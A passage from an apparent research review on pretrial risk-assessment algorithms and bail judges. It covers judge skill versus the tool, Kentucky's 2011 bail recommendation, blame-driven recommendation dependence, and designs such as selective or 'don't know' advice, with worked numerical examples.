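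High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often and at similar risk scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the tool used. Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, and estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judges had always decided as predicted. The predicted decisions of the two groups did almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges' actual decisions did better than their predicted ones, while the low-skill judges' actual decisions did worse.

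The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from information the tool did not use. That information is easier to identify here than in most studies, because these judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the researchers could read the report too. It included details the tool did not use. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to others, which did predict it.

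Low-skill judges also reacted more to other defendants' arrests. After a judge heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, low-skill judges' release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' rates did not noticeably change. Across all judges, the fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. It did not measurably reduce misconduct among those released. This reaction was clearly noise, because one person's arrest is very weak evidence of whether an unrelated defendant will come to court.

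Twenty-eight judges answered a survey about how they set money bail. The high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, and less to demographic factors such as race. This is consistent with the court data, although a survey of 28 judges is weak evidence on its own.

Better prediction may not fully explain the high-skill judges' advantage. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 percentage points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of the advantage came from these conditions rather than from better choices about whom to release.

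The small number of judges is another limit. Ten per cent of 62 is about six people, and the standard error on the share is 6 points, so the true number could be close to zero or twice as high. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how any one judge performs. The differences between judges are probably not just luck, because performance in earlier and later cases had a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. But the researchers could not tell from a judge's experience, politics or legal training who would do well. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the evidence is weak because this was one barely significant result among eight traits.

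The city's judges also had less opportunity than most to learn information the tool lacked. Prosecutors almost never attended the hearings, and judges rarely asked the defendant questions. In Dane County, where the judge had more information, the judge alone did better than the tool alone. The 90% figure is good evidence about quick decisions made from paperwork, but it may not apply to a judge who holds a proper hearing.

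### How predictable judges are

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how far a simple rule can reproduce a judge's decisions. It covers 22,361 bail decisions made from 2020 to 2025 by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which requires no money up front, and a secured bond, which does. To find such a rule for each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of questions such as "Is the defendant over 24?" and "Is there an earlier warrant?"

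Decision trees at most five questions deep matched at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. But Manchanda and colleagues had first removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of a magistrate's best trees could predict, which was bound to make the remaining decisions look more rule-like. With all cases included, the best trees from a related method matched at least 85% of decisions for only four magistrates, and the median was 78%.

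The removed cases are the most relevant to the question of private information. The researchers read the records of 100 of them, and every one involved a mistake on a form, charges in another county or details missing from the data. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted a personal bond. Two other defendants had the same recorded charge, so an algorithm with the same court data would have treated them alike, but the violence was much worse in one case and only the defendant in the other got a personal bond.

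The magistrates also differed a great deal from each other. Two similar cases got the same decision about 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. For defendants aged 24 or under, the rules fitted to two of the magistrates gave opposite answers 94% of the time. A predictable magistrate may still predict defendants' behaviour badly, and Manchanda and colleagues had no data on what happened after release, so they could not say which magistrates had the better rules.

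### Steering every judge, or only some

In the mid-Atlantic city, steering every judge towards the tool would probably have reduced misconduct. If each judge had kept their own release rate but followed the tool's ranking, misconduct among released people would have fallen by about 2.4 points. On average, low-skill judges did 3.5 points worse than the tool and the other judges did 1.5 points better, which implies that low-skill judges handled about 78% of the cases. Steering only them would have reduced misconduct by 0.78 × 3.5, or about 2.7 points. That is only about 0.3 points more than steering everyone, and it assumes the designer knew exactly which judges were in each group.

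This calculation concerns averages in one city. It assumes that the designer wants only accurate rankings and leaves each judge's cut-off unchanged. A designer with different aims could use the same influence to jail more people. The balance also changes where judges know more, as in Dane County.

A designer could choose which cases to steer instead of which judges. Rambachan simulated handing decisions to an algorithm only for the New York judges who had failed the test, and only at the two ends of the risk range, where their mistakes occurred. On a worst-case measure that weighs missed hearings against detention, this partial handover was never worse than leaving the decisions to the judges and was up to 20% better. When the algorithm took over all of those judges' decisions, the result depended on how the two harms were weighted, and under some weightings it was up to 25% worse. That favours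 steering judges strongly on the defendants with the highest and lowest risk and leaving them more freedom on the rest.

Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the tool the facts that the better judges use. If the tool accounted for mental health and substance abuse, steering judges toward its recommendations would override less of their private information.

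## Can a recommendation change decisions when it tells the judge nothing new?

A recommendation might change judges' decisions even when it tells them nothing new, and Kentucky provides a test. Judges there could already hear a defendant's risk level before setting bail. In June 2011, the state legislature added a recommendation based on that level, but court staff did not change how they calculated it. If recommendations work only by informing judges, bail decisions should have stayed the same.

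### What changed in June 2011

Kentucky's pretrial officers, who work for the courts, interviewed people after booking and answered twelve yes-or-no questions about each of them, worth up to 24 points. McKay (2025) prints the full list in *Who decides?*. A man with another case pending (7 points), an earlier missed hearing (2), misdemeanor convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would score 13, the top of the moderate band. A prior felony conviction would have added one point and made him high risk.

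| Points | Level the judge heard | Recommendation before June 2011 | Recommendation from June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Low | None | No money bail |
| 6 to 13 | Moderate | None | No money bail |
| 14 to 24 | High | None | None |

The officer then phoned a judge within 24 hours of booking. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes eight sample calls, in which officers gave the person's name and age, the risk information, the charges and an account of the incident from the police report. The judge heard the risk level but not the points, and decided within a few minutes without seeing the defendant.

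The new recommendation came from House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, after the state's incarcerated population had grown for a decade. The bill recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money, which Albright calls "lenient bail". Judges could still set money bail but had to give a reason, and in practice a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

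The legislature set a cut-off that recommended lenient bail far more often than judges had been granting it. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match their existing practice, the cut-off would have had to be 4 points instead of 14. The legislature chose the higher cut-off to steer judges toward leniency, without any new estimate of risk.

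### Two predictions

Albright's model assumes that judges care about blame. If a judge gives lenient bail and the defendant misses court or gets arrested again, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge sets money bail and the defendant can't pay, nobody finds out whether jail was necessary. The judge compares two expected costs:

cost of lenient bail = risk of misconduct × blame for misconduct

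cost of money bail = chance the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

Suppose the judge's loss is 10 from blame for misconduct and 3 from jailing someone, and half of the people who get money bail can't pay it. The expected loss from money bail is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. For a man with a 20% risk of misconduct, the expected loss from lenient bail is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the judge sets money bail.

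Now the legislature recommends lenient bail for him. If the judge treats the recommendation only as information, it adds nothing, because the officer has already said that the man's risk is low or moderate, and the judge still sets money bail. But the judge may also be able to point to the legislature if something goes wrong. If that lowers the blame from 10 to 7, the expected blame from lenient bail falls to 1.4, and the judge chooses it. The judge still thinks the risk is 20%, but the judge's cut-off has risen from 15% to about 21%.

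The two theories therefore differ on low- and moderate-risk cases. If recommendations only inform judges, bail decisions should stay the same, but if recommendations make a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, bail should become more lenient. Neither theory predicts a change for high-risk cases, which got no recommendation.

The first prediction is a little too strict, because a recommendation could give a judge new information even if the judge already knew the risk level. An officer who said "moderate" did not say what percentage of moderate-risk people miss court, so a judge might have inferred from the recommendation that the percentage was lower than he or she had thought.

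### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

Albright used two designs on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The first, difference-in-differences, compares the change in lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases with the change for high-risk cases. Anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone should affect both groups equally, so the comparison removes it. Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, from a base of 31%, an increase of about half. Lenient bail rose at every risk score from 0 to 13.

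This design assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. They did move in parallel before it, but Albright had less than three months of data from that period, because Kentucky had changed the tool's weights in March 2011 and earlier scores were not usable.

The second design focuses on marginal cases, with scores close to the line between 13 and 14. After the law, people just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than people just above it. Part of that gap is unrelated to the recommendation. The judge heard "moderate" for people below the line and "high" for people above it, and about 60% of those just above had a prior felony conviction, compared with about 40% just below. These differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. The difference-in-discontinuities method subtracts the earlier gap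 from the later one, leaving 6.2 percentage points. People with a score of 14 got lenient bail 16% of the time, so this is an increase of about 40%.

The main threat to both designs is that the law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may therefore have started hearing levels at the same time as recommendations. Albright checked how common this was at the scale's other boundary, between 5 and 6 points, where the level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation was the same on both sides.

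| Boundary | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

If every judge heard the level after the law, the ratio of 7.9 to 9.9 suggests that judges had used it in about 80% of cases before. Call the effect of the recommendation *R*, the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" *L*, and the effect of the difference in felony convictions *F*. At the upper boundary,

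before the law: 0.8*L* + *F* = 6.5

after the law: *R* + *L* + *F* = 12.7

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*. *F* can't be negative if felony convictions only make judges stricter, so *L* is at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. *R* therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright's estimate of a 30 to 40% rise in lenient bail for marginal cases comes from this range.

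The lower end of that range depends heavily on the 80%. If judges had used the level in only half of cases before the law, the same arithmetic would put the lower end of the recommendation's effect at zero. The 80% is a ratio of two estimates, one of them based on less than three months of data, so it could be fairly inaccurate.

Albright's estimate has come down over time. The March 2024 draft reported a 50% increase for marginal cases, based on 7.6 percentage points, and McKay's article still reports that figure. The 40% figure is the 2025 version's estimate before the adjustment for newly heard levels. Measured in percentage points from a base of 16%, the estimated increases are all within three points of each other.

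The most convincing check uses people charged with misdemeanors who scored zero, about 7% of cases. They had no missed hearings, no pending case and no convictions, and a judge could hear all of this within seconds. The judge would have learned very little from the word "low", or from a hint that low-risk people usually come to court. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. That rise is hard to explain by anything the judges learned about risk.

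### What else was in the law

House Bill 463 also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which could have changed which people came before a bail judge. Albright used the Louisville police department's written procedures to identify the affected charges and excluded those cases from the analysis.

The duty to give a reason is harder to rule out. It began on the same day as the recommendation and applied to the same defendants, so neither design can separate its effect from the recommendation's. Albright doesn't test it on its own. Having to say "flight risk" takes a second and seems unlikely to stop a judge who is seriously worried about a defendant. But with decisions this quick, many judges may have had only a slight preference for money bail, and a small nuisance might be enough to change their decisions.

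Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe release without a secured financial bond as the "presumptive default" under the statute. Some judges presumably think they should respect a statutory default even if no one would blame them for ignoring it. A software company's recommendation would lack this authority, so the Kentucky estimate may be too high for tools without a law behind them.

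Albright says only that the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability. That caution seems right, because there is fairly strong evidence that judges changed their decisions without learning much about risk, but only indirect evidence that fear of blame was the reason.

### Black and white defendants with the same score

The 2024 draft also compares defendants by race, an analysis that the 2025 version leaves out. Before the law took effect, Black defendants with low or moderate scores got lenient bail 30% of the time, and white defendants with such scores got it 31% of the time. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap appeared even between people with identical scores.

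Black defendants had higher scores on average, so fewer of them qualified for the recommendation. If every judge had given lenient bail to exactly the people who qualified, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to get it. The actual difference was 9.3 percentage points.

Most of the gap came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright let the law's effect vary by judge, the racial difference in the effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, under 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the figure is above 30%. Judges in that handful of counties responded less to the recommendation, for defendants of both races. A judge whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded about 4 points less.

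Albright speculates that judges in racially mixed places may expect less political cover from a recommendation. The relationship between a judge's caseload and response is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether the county is rural, so something else about urban courts could explain the difference. Whatever the explanation, the legislature made the same recommendation for everyone with the same score, and this still produced a racial gap that had not existed before.

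### Why few more people went home

Megan Stevenson had already studied the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), and her results look much less impressive. As Stevenson and Doleac summarise them, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

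The two studies mostly measure different outcomes. Albright measures whether the judge required money bail, while the 4 points refer to whether the person got out of jail. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, the ways to get out on money bail include paying the full amount in cash, paying 10% of it, or pledging property worth twice the bail. If a judge drops money bail for someone who would have paid it, the rate of lenient bail rises but the release rate does not.

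Before the law, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail and 63% were released before trial. If everyone with lenient bail was released, the other 32 points were people who paid money bail, almost half of the 69% who were given it. If the additional 15% of defendants who got lenient bail after the law were typical of those with money bail, a little over half of them would otherwise have stayed in jail, and the release rate should have risen by about 8 points. The actual rise was smaller, which suggests that judges mainly dropped money bail for people who could have paid it. Those people kept their money, but the change did little to reduce the number of defendants in jail. This calculation is only approximate because the two studies use different samples.

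The studies agree fairly well where they measure the same thing. The Intercept (2020) reports that Stevenson found a 13-point increase in release without having to post bail in the months after the law, with a larger effect for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright found a 15-point increase.

One result also sounds large and the other small because of what each is compared with. A rise of 15 points is about half of the original 31%, but full compliance would have required a rise of 69 points, so judges moved less than a quarter of the way. Stevenson and Doleac report that the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and so overruled the recommendation nearly two thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70% and others to almost nobody. Albright's range of 4.6 to 6.2 points covers only people near the cut-off, most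 of whom got money bail both before and after the law.

Albright's data end in June 2013, and the effect faded later. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept, which reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Kentucky replaced its tool with the PSA in July 2013, so part of the fading happened under a different score, and we can't easily tell how much of it came from judges losing interest in the recommendation. A legislature that wants lasting change probably can't count on the effect of the first two years to persist.

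### Cover against blame

Stevenson and Doleac made a version of the blame argument before Albright did, suggesting that mandatory risk scores could, in theory, give judges political cover to be lenient "when that is their preference". Cover reduces the blame a judge risks by releasing someone, but it gives a judge who wants that person in jail no reason to release them. This could help explain why Kentucky's judges differed so much in their response.

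They also compare Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk tool. Kentucky elects its judges, whereas New Jersey's governor appoints them, and both governors in office around the time of the reform supported it, so New Jersey judges had less to fear from releasing people. But New Jersey changed much more of its bail system than Kentucky did, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of either the tool or the judges' incentives alone.

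A recommendation can also expose a judge who goes against it to more blame. Albright cites a case in Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill several people. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. In the example above, a recommendation to detain might raise the blame for misconduct after release from 10 to 13, which would lower the judge's cut-off from 15% to about 12%. Economists have modelled this extra penalty for going against a recommendation, which they call recommendation dependence.

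In Albright's model, recommendations to release don't expose judges in the same way. A judge who ignores one and sets money bail runs little risk, because nobody can prove that the defendant would have behaved well. Recommendations can make release safer or riskier for the judge, but they do little to make money bail riskier, so a designer may find it easier to increase detention than to reduce it.

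Judges can also cite a score to justify a decision it did not influence. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, who invoked risk scores selectively to justify harsher decisions, partly because of heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. In court data, a judge who cites a high score after deciding on detention would look the same as one whom the score had persuaded.

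Elections are a more direct test, because they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing what the judge knows about a defendant. Angelova and colleagues found that judges in competitive partisan races briefly followed recommendations to detain more often before the election. The blame theory predicts this rise, since releasing someone against a tool's advice is riskiest for a judge just before people vote.

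Judges becoming harsher overall could produce some of the same pattern. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that judges give harsher sentences as re-election approaches, and a judge who detains more people will automatically follow more recommendations to detain. The study is therefore stronger evidence that scrutiny changes how often judges follow a tool than that the recommendation itself protects them.

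Misconduct barely changed, so Angelova and colleagues concluded that public scrutiny, at least through competitive partisan elections, does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

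## What is lost when going against the recommendation is costly for the judge?

A judge who risks more blame for releasing someone against a tool's advice will sometimes detain a person who seemed fit for release. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) calculate how much a designer who agrees with the judge about everything else loses from this recommendation dependence. In their model, the extra penalty applies only when the judge overrides the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

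### How the penalty moves the judge's cut-off

The judge chooses between detention, the safe action, and release, the risky one. Needlessly detaining someone incurs a loss of c_I, and releasing someone who then misses court incurs a loss of c_II. The designer first fixes a rule for making recommendations. In each case, the judge sees a private signal *H* and the recommendation, but not the algorithm's signal *M*, and then decides. The designer and the judge both know how *H* and *M* relate to the risk.

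The designer cares only about c_I and c_II. The judge also faces a penalty Δ_II after overriding "detain" if the defendant misses a hearing, and a penalty Δ_I after overriding "release" if the detention was needless.

Suppose the algorithm recommends detention and the judge puts the risk at *p*. The judge compares two expected costs:

cost of release = *p* × (c_II + Δ_II)

cost of detention = (1 − *p*) × c_I

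After a recommendation to detain, the judge releases only people whose risk is below *p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II), the point at which the expected costs of releasing and detaining are equal. With c_I = 1 and c_II = 3, this cut-off is 25% without a penalty and 12.5% with a penalty of Δ_II = 4. After a recommendation to release, the cut-off is (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + Δ_I + c_II), which rises with the penalty Δ_I. If Δ_I = 1, it is 40%.

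A recommendation therefore changes the judge's estimate of *p*, which helps, but it also moves the cut-off, which makes the decision worse by the designer's standard.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two sources for the penalty. The first is institutional, since a bad outcome after an ignored warning invites audits and complaints. If this is the source, Δ_I is probably small for bail judges, because their needless detentions stay hidden. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the judge treats the recommended action as a reference point and counts losses relative to it twice as much as gains, the judge behaves as if Δ_I = c_I and Δ_II = c_II.

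The field evidence for such penalties is indirect. It comes from Angelova and colleagues' study of elections and Albright's work on Kentucky. The Kentucky judges may have responded to being blamed less for releasing defendants, which this model leaves out.

A flat cost for every override, such as extra paperwork, would shift the cut-offs in the same directions. But if that cost exceeded c_I, the judge would follow a recommendation to detain someone certain to come to court.

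### A worked example

In McLaughlin and Spiess's main example, *H* and *M* are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A released defendant misses court if *H* + *M* is at least 1, so half of all defendants would miss court if released. Both signals together always determine whether a defendant would miss court, but in most cases one signal alone is not enough. Let c_I = 1 and c_II = 3.

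A judge with no advice who sees *H* = 0.2 knows that the defendant will miss court only if *M* is at least 0.8, which is a 20% risk. In general, the judge estimates the risk as *H* and releases defendants with *H* up to 1/4. Wrongly released people then make up (1/4)²/2 = 1/32 of all defendants, and needlessly detained people make up (3/4)²/2 = 9/32. The expected loss is 3 × 1/32 + 9/32 = 0.375.

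Now the algorithm recommends detention whenever *M* is above 1/2. For people with that recommendation, the risk is 2*H* (or 100% once *H* reaches 1/2), so a judge with a 25% cut-off releases those with *H* up to 1/8. For people with a recommendation to release, the risk is zero until *H* reaches 1/2 and 2*H* − 1 after that, so the judge releases those with *H* up to 5/8. In each group, wrong releases make up 1/128 of all defendants and needless detentions 9/128. Since a wrong release counts three times as much as a needless detention, the total loss is 2 × (3 + 9)/128 = 0.1875, half the loss without the advice.

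A penalty of Δ_II = 4 lowers the cut-off after a "detain" recommendation to 12.5%, and the judge releases only people with *H* up to 1/16. As the penalty grows without limit, the judge stops releasing anyone against the recommendation. Decisions about people recommended for release do not change.

| | Wrong releases per 10,000 defendants | Needless detentions per 10,000 | Expected loss per defendant |
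|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 313 | 2,813 | 0.375 |
| Advice, no penalty | 156 | 1,406 | 0.1875 |
| Advice, Δ_II = 4 | 98 | 1,660 | 0.195 |
| Advice, unlimited Δ_II | 78 | 1,953 | 0.219 |

The difference between the second row and the last comes from 625 people in every 10,000. The algorithm recommends detaining them, but the judge's own signal is 1/8 or lower. Without a penalty, the judge releases all of them, and 547 come to court while 78 do not. With an unlimited penalty, the judge detains all of them, which prevents 78 missed hearings, worth 3 × 78 = 234, but needlessly detains 547 people. The net loss is 313 per 10,000 defendants, or 0.031 per defendant.

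A judge who follows the recommendation to avoid the penalty still has the information that would have separated some people from others with the same recommendation, but no longer acts on it. If the penalty is unlimited, everyone the algorithm recommends detaining gets the same decision, whatever *H* is.

A moderate penalty does much less damage. At Δ_II = 4, the judge changes the decision for half of those 625 people, but these are the closer calls and account for only a quarter of the total loss. The other three quarters come from the people the judge was most confident about releasing.

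### When advice is worse than none

Some of this holds beyond the example. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, for any fixed rule and any distribution of signals, a larger penalty never makes the judge follow the recommendation less often and never reduces the designer's loss.

Advice with a penalty can also be worse than no advice. In the example, even an unlimited Δ_II leaves the judge better off than deciding alone. But if Δ_I is unlimited too, the judge follows every recommendation, and the loss rises to 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the judge alone. A better rule, which recommends detention whenever *M* is above 1/4, lowers the loss only to 0.375. With both Δ_I and Δ_II unlimited, every rule would do worse than no recommendation if the algorithm's information were less useful than the judge's.

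This argument assumes that judges use their private information well. In the model, a judge who faces no penalty overrides a recommendation only if doing so lowers the expected loss. Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city ranked defendants worse than the tool did. For judges like these, a penalty would suppress noise as well as private information, and decisions might improve. The model seems to fit Dane County better, where the judge did better than the tool.

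The designer and the judge may also disagree about how bad each error is. McLaughlin and Spiess mention that a penalty could then help the designer. Suppose, in their example, that the judge considers both errors equally bad, while the designer still considers a missed hearing three times as bad. Without a penalty, the designer's loss is 0.25, because the judge releases too many people by the designer's standard. A penalty of Δ_II = 2 moves the judge's cut-off after a "detain" recommendation from 50% to the designer's preferred 25%, and the loss falls to 0.219. A larger penalty moves the cut-off too low, and an unlimited one brings the loss back to 0.25. A designer who wants more detention than the judge does could therefore gain from making overrides moderately risky, though only by the designer's own values.

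### Why the best advice is not the algorithm's own decision

An algorithm deciding alone in the example would detain everyone with *M* above 1/4, because a missed hearing is three times as bad as a needless detention. For recommendations to a judge who faces no penalty for going against them, a cut-off of 1/2 is better, giving a loss of 0.1875 compared with 0.234 for a cut-off of 1/4.

The algorithm can be less cautious when a judge makes the decision, since the judge will apply the 25% cut-off anyway. The judge lacks information about *M*. A "detain" recommendation narrows *M* down very little if three quarters of defendants get it, so an even split is more informative.

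Once there is a penalty for overriding "detain", the designer should recommend detention less often. With an unlimited penalty, the best cut-off moves from 1/2 to 4/7, so 43% of defendants get "detain" instead of 50%. The judge then ignores private information about fewer defendants, and those defendants are riskier on average. This reduces the loss only slightly, from 0.219 to 0.214, which recovers about a seventh of the damage from the penalty.

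McLaughlin and Spiess's general proof of this result covers only small penalties. It also assumes that the judge's and the algorithm's private signals are independent once we account for the facts they share.

The judge also has to know that the cut-off has changed. Suppose there is no penalty and the designer uses the better cut-off of 1/2, but the judge believes that the algorithm recommends what it would decide itself. The judge then takes "release" as a stronger reassurance than it is and "detain" as a weaker warning than it is. The loss is 0.266, which is worse than the 0.234 from recommending the algorithm's own decisions to a judge who understands them.

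The difference between good advice and good decisions also appears with real people. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), 1,083 online participants each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Whether an applicant was good depended on the job and on a personality type from A to E. Participants knew only the job, and the algorithm had only the type. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants.

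One algorithm recommended the decisions it would have made itself, which meant hiring everyone except type A. A second based its recommendations only on the applicants who weren't engineers, on the assumption that participants would hire the engineers anyway. As a result, it recommended against hiring type E, unlike the first.

| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's own best decisions | 76.2% |
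| Its own best decisions, with silence on some types | 78.8% |
| Best decisions for non-engineers | 81.6% |
| Best decisions for non-engineers, with silence on some types | 80.1% |

An algorithm deciding alone could have got at most 76% right, so the second algorithm's advice led to better decisions than either an algorithm or the participants could have made alone. Participants overrode it more often than the first (26% compared with 20%), presumably mostly for engineers, where its advice was wrong. A court that chose between the two by how often people agreed with them would have picked the first algorithm, even though it was worse.

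The experiment doesn't test recommendation dependence, since participants faced no penalty for overriding the recommendation. They also saw a chart of how jobs and types related to ability and an explanation of the algorithm's rule, and few judges get information that clear.

### Saying nothing in uncertain cases

The other remedy is to let the algorithm return "don't know" in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that judges face no penalty in those cases, so judges use their private information fully.

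In the first example, a designer facing no penalty would split *M* into equal thirds for "release", "don't know" and "detain". The loss would fall from 0.1875 with two answers to 0.125, because three answers carry more information. With an unlimited Δ_II, the best rule gives "detain" to only 27% of defendants and divides the rest equally between the other two answers, which lowers the loss from 0.214 to 0.136. The improvement is larger with the penalty because "don't know" both adds information and reduces the number of defendants for whom the judge ignores *H*.

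McLaughlin and Spiess also show that with a "don't know" option, some recommendation rule always does at least as well as both the judge alone and the algorithm alone. A designer can match the judge alone by answering "don't know" every time, and can do at least as well as the algorithm alone by recommending the algorithm's decisions. The penalty makes overrides rarer, but a judge who shares the designer's aims and weighs the evidence correctly will still override only when this helps.

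Silence is harder to use when the judge sees a full risk score, because a high score may imply a recommendation to detain even if nobody writes one down. (If the judge has the full score and shares the designer's aims, an explicit recommendation adds only distortion, and the designer should leave it out.)

McLaughlin and Spiess use a second example in which the risk of a missed hearing is (*H* + *M*)/2 and either error adds 1 to the loss. The judge can work out *M* from the score, and should release anyone for whom *H* + *M* is at most 1. A judge who treats any *M* above 1/2 as advice to detain, and faces a penalty of Δ_II = 1 for ignoring it, will detain some people who should be released. The penalty adds about 0.015 to the loss.

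Now suppose the county withholds the score whenever *M* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The judge takes a missing score to mean about 0.5, which is exactly on the line, so it implies no recommendation. The lost detail costs about 0.0003, while removing the penalty in those cases saves about 0.0056. On balance, this recovers about a third of the damage. The lost detail costs so little because a score near the middle rarely changes which decision is best, and when it does, the two options are nearly equally good. (The paper's text has the two sides of the line the wrong way round. The saving comes from scores just above 1/2, the only withheld ones that had carried a penalty.)

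This works only if the judge treats a missing score as neutral. If the county instead withheld scores for *M* between 0.5 and 0.7, a judge who knew the rule would take a missing score to mean about 0.6, so withholding it would amount to recommending detention. Even withholding every score may not restore the judge's unassisted decision if the judge knows that the average defendant is above the line and feels bound by that. McLaughlin and Spiess can therefore guarantee a result at least as good as the judge's unassisted decision only where the average risk is neutral.

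In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested the effect of showing an algorithm's pretrial predictions only in some cases. Each online participant estimated how likely each of 50 real defendants was to break their release terms. One group always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own. In another, a second model compared the participant's first estimate with the algorithm's and showed the algorithm's only if it was likely to be better, which happened in 37% of cases.

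On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1, participants averaged 0.719 without advice, 0.770 with constant advice and 0.781 with selective advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The gain from selective over constant advice was fairly small on this measure. Selective advice also reduced false positives from 38% to 23% but raised false negatives from 42% to 51%, which a designer who worries most about missed hearings might not want.

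Rarer advice also seemed to have more effect. Participants accepted it about 74% of the time when it was selective and 31% when it was constant. Good timing doesn't fully explain this, because the rate was still 68% in a group that got advice in randomly chosen cases. A designer who wants to steer people might therefore do better by advising them less often.

Withholding a recommendation can also be better when the judge faces no penalty for going against it. A judge and an algorithm often rely on some of the same facts, and the judge may count them twice. Suppose a defendant's risk is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, before the judge learns of an earlier missed hearing that doubles the odds. The judge's estimate rises to 40%. If the tool then raises its score because of the same missed hearing, and the judge treats this as fresh evidence, the odds double again and the estimate rises to 57%. *A Bayesian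 Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this error and finds that when the overlap is moderate, people do better without advice from a weak algorithm. A sufficiently good algorithm still helps them despite the double counting.

### When advice replaces the judge's own questions

The models so far treat the judge's private information as given. In practice, judges have to ask about a defendant's job or read the police report to get it, and advice may make this seem less worthwhile.

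*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which a person can either accept the algorithm's answer or put in the effort to work the case out. Suppose a judge would be right 80% of the time after ten minutes with the file, and the tool is right 75% of the time. A judge who thinks the extra five points of accuracy are not worth ten minutes will follow the tool. In court data, this would look much like the effect of a penalty, even though the judge does not fear blame.

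A judge who investigates less may still decide just as well, since the advice may replace what the judge would have found out. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a rational person who gets advice first and then chooses how much more effort to put into learning. They measure the quality of the final decision without subtracting that effort, because the people affected by a decision don't benefit from the effort the decision-maker saves.

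They prove that advice never lowers the average quality of decisions when there are only two possibilities, such as the defendant coming to court or not. This holds for any set of actions and payoffs, and for a broad class of costs of learning. With three or more possibilities, advice can lower the average quality of decisions.

Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the patient's condition is severe (a 10% chance), 1 if it is mild (30%) and −3 if it is one that makes treatment harmful (60%). Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests, and the resulting decisions are worth 0.364 on average. The tests cost 0.244, leaving a net benefit of 0.120.

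An algorithm then identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average. Among the remaining patients, the harmful condition is now twice as likely as the mild one, and further tests are no longer worthwhile for the doctor, who rationally skips them and treats none of these patients. Decision quality falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, while the doctor's net benefit rises to 0.300. The loss falls on patients with mild conditions whom the tests would have found.

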